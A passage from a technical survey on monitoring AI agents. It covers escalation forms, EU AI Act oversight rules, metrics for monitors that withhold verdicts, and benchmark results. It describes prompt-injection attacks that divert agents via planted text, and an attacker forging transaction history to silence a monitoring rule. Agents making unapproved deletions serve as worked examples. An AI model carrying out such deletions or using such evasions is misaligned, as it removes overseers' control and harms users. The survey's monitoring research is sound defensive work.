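A reviewer with three minutes can't reconstruct a run from its full trace. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitors can find the decisions that a user should verify. Each reference answer describes the decision, its effect and the choice the user has to make, and gives the smallest sufficient set of evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that a request should show whether the action is reversible and let people distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach.

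A monitor that uses progression can supply most of this automatically, because it already stores the residual obligation. For the migration, an escalation at 14:05 might read:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Delete all customer records in the old database. A snapshot exists, but nobody has tested restoring it. |
| Rule | No deletion before a person approves it. |
| Why the verdict is open | It is unclear whether the approver's message was an approval. |
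| Event awaited | A clear yes or no from the approver. |
| Evidence | The message "Fine by me, once you've checked the copy", which the labeller rates as probably not an approval. The approval system has no ticket. |
| Remaining obligation | Close the access opened at 14:02. |
| Time left | Seven minutes, until 14:12. |
| Choices | Approve this deletion only, refuse it, or contact the approver. |
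| If nobody answers by 14:10 | The software refuses the deletion and closes access. |

The evidence should come from the recorded events, not from the agent's account of them, for the same reason that Anthropic's classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations. The reviewer's choice should also be narrow. Codex lets users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session (OpenAI, *running codex safely*), but approval for the session would cover later deletions the reviewer hasn't seen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the agent should resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. The monitor can then add that decision to the trace.

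A clear form may make reviewers faster and more confident without making them more accurate, as happened with the browser agent, so the company has to test its reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes planting harmless but wrong requests among the real ones and blocking the planted ones before they take effect, whatever the reviewer decides. It also proposes measuring how often reviewers reject requests, how quickly they respond and what the agent does in the meantime. If reviewers miss most of the planted requests, the company can't count their approval as protection.

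Other remedies aim to keep reviewers attentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, choosing reviewers with the right expertise and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Yu and colleagues propose a second inspection when one reviewer has approved a long series of cases. These proposals are sensible but need testing. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, a visible failure had only a brief effect, which suggests that an occasional reminder won't be enough.

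### Human oversight under EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people are creditworthy. An ordinary data migration would usually fall outside it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

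- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Act also requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not generally require a person to approve every action, but for remote biometric identification, Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

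As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 to those in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The dates in force are in the amended text of the Act.

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is not enough if an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system then needs controls during the run, such as a confirmation before the action. Article 14's requirement that a system stop in a safe state matters for agents too, because simply ending the process could leave records half moved and the database open.

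## Measuring monitors that may withhold a verdict

A company needs to know whether a monitor will catch an unapproved deletion in time, and how many cases it will send to reviewers. Most tests of agent monitors don't measure either, because they count how many finished runs the monitor classifies correctly. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two monitors that flag every harmful run. One raises the alarm at the first harmful step and the other at the last step of the run. Both are 100% accurate, but the second raises the alarm too late to prevent any harm.

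A finished run also contains more evidence than the same run partway through, so a monitor can get better at judging finished runs and worse at judging unfinished ones. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, a safety model fine-tuned from a general model, scored higher than that general model on whole runs but lower on single steps.

Accuracy also has no place for "undecided", although that is often the correct verdict on a prefix.

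### Six measures

Suppose the company tests a monitor on 20 recorded migrations of ten steps each. Five contain an unapproved deletion and 15 are benign. After each step, the monitor reports "safe", "unsafe" or "undecided". "Unsafe" would interrupt the agent, and "undecided" before an irreversible action would send the case to a reviewer. With invented results, the measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Example |
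|---|---|---|
| Coverage | decided prefixes / all prefixes | 120/200 = 60% |
| Error among decided prefixes | wrong definite verdicts / decided prefixes | 6/120 = 5% |
| Lead time | step of the harmful action − step of the first warning | 4, 2, 1 and 0 steps; no warning in the fifth run |
| Early warnings | harmful runs with a warning before the harmful action / harmful runs | 3/5 = 60% |
| False interruptions | interruptions in benign runs / benign runs | 3/15 = 0.2 per run |
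| Escalations | escalated cases / all runs | 12/20 = 0.6 per run |

A lead time of zero is enough for a gate that checks the deletion before it takes effect, but a person who has to read the case needs longer. Three of the four warnings came early, but the denominator of that 75% leaves out the harmful run that had no warning.

No single measure is enough, because a monitor that reports "unsafe" at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead time, and one that always reports "undecided" makes no errors.

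The average number of escalations doesn't show how they are spread across runs, since twelve escalations could come from twelve runs or from two. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) therefore uses the share of runs with at least one escalated step. It distinguishes this measure from the share of runs in which the monitor is wrong at some step, which nobody can observe in live use because the correct verdicts aren't known. A monitor that gives wrong verdicts with high confidence will have many errors and few escalations.

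### How to score "undecided"

Take three monitors and 100 prefixes, of which 80 are safe and 20 unsafe. Monitor A often withholds a verdict, B never does, and C does so mostly on unsafe prefixes:

| Monitor | Right | Wrong | Undecided, in fact safe | Undecided, in fact unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 88 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 78 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

Each way of scoring "undecided" puts them in a different order:

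| Monitor | Accuracy if "undecided" counts as safe | Accuracy if it counts as unsafe | Error among decided prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| B | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| C | 82% | 92% | 5% |

Scoring should match what the software does with an undecided verdict. If the agent continues, "undecided" has the same effect as "safe", and if the gate refuses the action, "undecided" has the same effect as "unsafe". If a reviewer decides, the test should treat the verdict as an abstention and report coverage next to the error rate.

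Published studies differ on how to score an undecided verdict. The multi-aspect study of simulated evacuations counted an escalated call as a success for the attacker, which treats "undecided" as safe. The monitor in *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) can pass an action, block it, or hold it when the evidence is weak or has built up over several steps. That paper counts a hold as an intervention, just like a block.

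A monitor that withholds more verdicts will give fewer wrong ones, even if it chooses which to withhold at random. Random abstention leaves the error rate among the remaining verdicts unchanged on average, so a useful monitor must have a lower error rate when it withholds the same share of verdicts. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) applied this test to a monitor that withheld an agent's answer after repeated tool errors or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. On 442 recorded runs, abstaining on tool errors alone did slightly better than random abstention, but not significantly. When the agent software showed the model the format each tool expected, most malformed calls disappeared, and the monitor using both criteria did worse than random abstention.

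A monitor can also get a 0% false alarm rate by never deciding. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations. For one set of web tasks, Gao had only 23 independent safe examples for setting the alarm limit. Keeping false alarms below 10% with 95% confidence requires at least 29, so the monitor abstained throughout. Gao does not count the resulting 0% rate as a success.

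On another set of tasks, one of Gao's monitors had an AUROC of 0.92. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. But with the alarm threshold set for 5% false alarms, the monitor detected none of the 38 cases with a harmful attempt. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would cause far too many false alarms for a company to use.

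### How to label a prefix

Every measure that counts errors needs a correct answer for each prefix. For rule 1, three common ways of choosing it give:

| Prefix | By the run's final outcome | By the first harmful step | By whether compliance is still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| snapshot, open access (the agent later deletes without approval) | unsafe | safe | undecided |
| snapshot, open access (a person later approves) | safe | safe | undecided |
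| snapshot, open access, delete | unsafe | unsafe | violated |
| snapshot, open access, approve | safe | safe | satisfied |

Labels based on the **final outcome** take little work to produce, because nobody has to review individual steps, and they reward forecasting. But the top rows show the same two events with opposite labels, so no monitor can get both right. These labels suit a monitor that reports a probability, since the company can then check its calibration.

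Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, limit this problem by counting a prefix as risky only if the run fails within a horizon of H steps. With a short horizon, the early prefixes of a failed run count as safe. A longer horizon gave earlier warnings in their tests, but on some benchmarks the monitor then caught fewer failures.

Outcome labels also miss violations in runs that complete their task. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful runs of a simulated shop assistant against five rules and found violations in 21 runs.

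**First harmful step.** This choice rewards prompt detection, but someone has to find the step in each run, and a warning just before it counts as a false alarm. Lin and colleagues soften this by giving partial risk to the steps before the harm. If the harm comes at step h, the label at an earlier step t within a fixed window is

exp(−(h − t − 1)/ρ)

With ρ = 2, the label is 1 at one step before the harm, 0.61 at two steps and 0.37 at three. The monitor then learns to treat the steps leading up to a harmful action as risky. In a related approach, AgentForesight learned from decisive errors. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) contrasts this with PrefixGuard's use of final outcomes.

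**Whether compliance is still possible.** These labels are the LTL3 verdicts. A monitor scores well against them by deciding exactly when the prefix settles the rule, and it gets no credit for a correct forecast. No prefix can settle rule 2, so a monitor that always reports "undecided" gets a perfect score on it. The company can use these labels to check whether a monitor computes its verdicts correctly, but not whether its warnings are useful.

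### Benchmarks on partial runs

StepShield tests monitors on 108 harmful runs by coding agents and 108 clean ones, all generated by language models. The monitor reads one proposed step at a time. A detection counts as timely if it comes at the first harmful step or up to three steps later.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Harmful runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Timely detections | Average delay in steps |
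|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95% | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | −0.4 |
| 847 text patterns | 54% | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | −5.0 |
| 23 behavioural constraints | 50% | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | −5.3 |
| patterns first, language model if unsure | 66% | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | −2.7 |

A negative delay means that the alarm came before the agent had done anything wrong. The text patterns flagged 86% of harmful runs, but mostly because of harmless steps. A monitor that flagged every run at a random step would have had about the same share of timely detections (24%). The share of harmful runs flagged hides this difference. Accuracy shows it in Felicia and colleagues' own results (95% for one monitor and 54% for the other), although they argue that accuracy hides it.

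The definition of "timely" is also lenient for irreversible actions, because an alarm three steps after a deletion still counts. Only 60% of the language model's alarms are correct if 8.1% of runs are harmful, as in the benchmark's larger collection, and only about 15% would be correct if 1% of runs were harmful.

Lin and colleagues measure the share of unsafe runs in which the monitor intervenes before the first harmful step. Their measure gives full credit for an alarm on a harmless early step, whereas StepShield gives none, so the figure means little without the false alarm rate. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps, DreamGuard intervened early in 96.3% of unsafe runs, by 3.6 steps on average, and flagged 3.7% of safe runs. GuardAgent, an older monitor, intervened early in 87.1% of unsafe runs but flagged 66.7% of safe ones.

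DreamGuard had trained on other runs from SafetyDrift, and the percentages suggest the test contained only about 27 safe runs. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark it hadn't trained on, it intervened early in 34.8% of unsafe runs and flagged 9.8% of safe ones. On the same benchmark, a version without the initial training stage intervened early in 63.0% of unsafe runs but flagged 92.0% of safe ones.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that make dangerous mistakes without any attacker. The researchers cut off 400 unsafe runs just after the first risky action and mixed them with 400 prefixes of safe runs. The best model, GPT-5.5, had an average F1 score of 64.4 on these prefixes, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 80.3 on complete runs. Specialised safety models scored between 35 and 58. Part of the drop from complete runs to prefixes may come from the different mix of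 safe and unsafe cases, and stronger models have come out since.

PrefixGuard predicts task failure on four benchmarks of web, customer-service and computer tasks. With the alarm threshold set for 10% false alarms, it flagged 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Some older methods flagged as many on three of the benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the run ended.

### Replaying recorded attacks

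In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos and colleagues measured how well temporal rules work on attacks that other researchers had recorded. They converted the recorded tool calls into events, rather than running an agent, and checked the events with MonPoly, an existing monitor for a logic that extends LTL with time limits and with variables for data such as account numbers.

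The main sources were two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo tests whether text planted in emails, files or web pages can divert an agent from its user's task. The replay used GPT-4o runs without any defence, in which 1,931 of 6,680 attacks had succeeded, plus 123 benign runs. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one but lead up to a harmful final call.

Five generic rules each required an approval before a certain type of action:

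- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- committing money
- sending data out
- changing a setting or operating a device

At least one rule flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks. On STAC, the rules flagged the harmful final call in 71.8% of chains. But they also flagged 36 of the 123 benign runs (29.3%, 95% interval 22% to 38%). Three other monitoring programs flagged the same number of STAC chains as MonPoly, so the false alarms are unlikely to come from a programming error in the monitor.

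Kekatos and colleagues also recorded when the first warning came:

| First warning | AgentDojo | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| before the final harmful call | 52.4% | 11.8% |
| only at that call | 17.7% | 61.5% |
| never | 29.9% | 26.7% |

For early warnings on AgentDojo, the median lead was one call and the longest was 13. STAC omits the final call from its recorded interaction, and the replay added it back. The steps before that call are designed to look harmless, so early warnings on STAC were bound to be rare.

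The 52.4% probably overstates how often the rules recognised an attack in advance. In AgentDojo, the agent often works on the user's task as well as the planted one, and a legitimate payment can trigger the money rule before the attack begins. StepShield would count such a warning as premature. On the banking tasks, the rules distinguished poorly between attacks and legitimate activity, flagging 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs.

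The cause is missing data. AgentDojo never records an approval, so the condition "without an earlier approval" is always true, and the rule "no payment without approval" becomes "no payment". Kekatos and colleagues note that a list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts. Rules with deadlines are even harder to test because none of the benchmarks records times. The researchers had to write their own logs to test a rule such as "export data only within 24 hours of consent".

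Labelling errors also affected the results. The program recognised approvals by keywords, including "ack" for "acknowledge". That keyword matched every tool with "slack" in its name, so adding someone to a Slack workspace counted as an approval and silenced the rules for the rest of the run. Fixing this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%.

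### What the record has to contain

Rules improved when the record included some history. For the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the money rule with one that flags only payments to accounts that don't appear in the user's earlier transactions. False alarms fell from 11 of 25 benign runs to 6, but detection also fell, from 79% to 70%.

But an attacker can write into that history. One planted line that listed the attacker's account as an earlier recipient stopped the new rule from firing in 94% of the runs it had flagged. The researchers then required the account to come from the answer to a lookup the agent itself had made. With that requirement, the planted line didn't stop the rule from firing in any of those runs, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. The two versions of the rule gave identical results when there was no attack, so tests without such an attack can't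 show the difference between them. An attacker who could also forge the lookup might still succeed.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event. For the migration, they would serve these purposes:

| Fields | Use |
|---|---|
| timestamp | checking rule 3's ten-minute limit |
| actor, tool, action, object, recipient | identifying who did what to which records, and who received anything |
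| approval ID | linking an approval to one particular deletion |
| session ID | separating this run's approvals from earlier ones |
| state before, state after | confirming whether the records still exist and access is open |
| source, trust domain | tracing where a fact came from and whether an outsider could have written it |

The agent software has all of this information when it calls a tool, so recording it takes little extra work. But the record doesn't help if nobody has a chance to approve anything. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start. In STAC, a user gives permission before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 chains. τ-bench requires its customer-service agents to ask before they change anything, and in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs the user gives such permission in time. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many a monitor would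 catch. Kekatos and colleagues recommend a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

### Why replay can't show how an agent reacts

Replay can't show what happens after an interruption. If a gate had refused the first flagged call, the rest of the recorded run wouldn't have happened. The agent might have asked for approval, given up, or tried another tool. The 29.3% is therefore an estimate of the share of benign runs a gate would interrupt, and nobody knows how many of those tasks would have failed. In the AgentLTL experiments by Elkoussy and Perez, warnings from a gate made runs longer because agents continued past points where they would otherwise have stopped, and recordings of the original runs don't contain those extra steps.

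Intervening on a monitor's predictions can greatly reduce an agent's success rate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail its task. The model had an AUROC of 0.94 on recorded steps. They then let it undo the agent's last action or add a warning during live runs. On a set of quiz-like questions, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to at most 38.5%, while that of another, GLM-4.7, fell by 0 to 4 percentage points.

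They explain the difference with three rates: p, the share of tasks that fail without intervention; r, the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes; and d, the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d

Intervention therefore raises the success rate only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the tasks, so the formula predicted a gain of about 4.5 points. The full test with 202 tasks found a gain of 2.8 points for one kind of warning. The pilot's estimate of d was rough because so few tasks succeeded without intervention.

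Violations and lost tasks have different costs in the migration, so the company should weight the formula by them. The cost model puts an unapproved deletion at $20,000 and a completed migration at $500. If 1% of runs would contain such a deletion, and a gate prevents 80% of those deletions but spoils 10% of the good migrations, the gate saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 20,000 = $160 per run and costs 0.99 × 0.1 × 500 = $49.50. At those rates it is worth having, even though it reduces the number of completed migrations. To measure the real rates, the company has to run the same migrations with and without the gate, on copies of the database.
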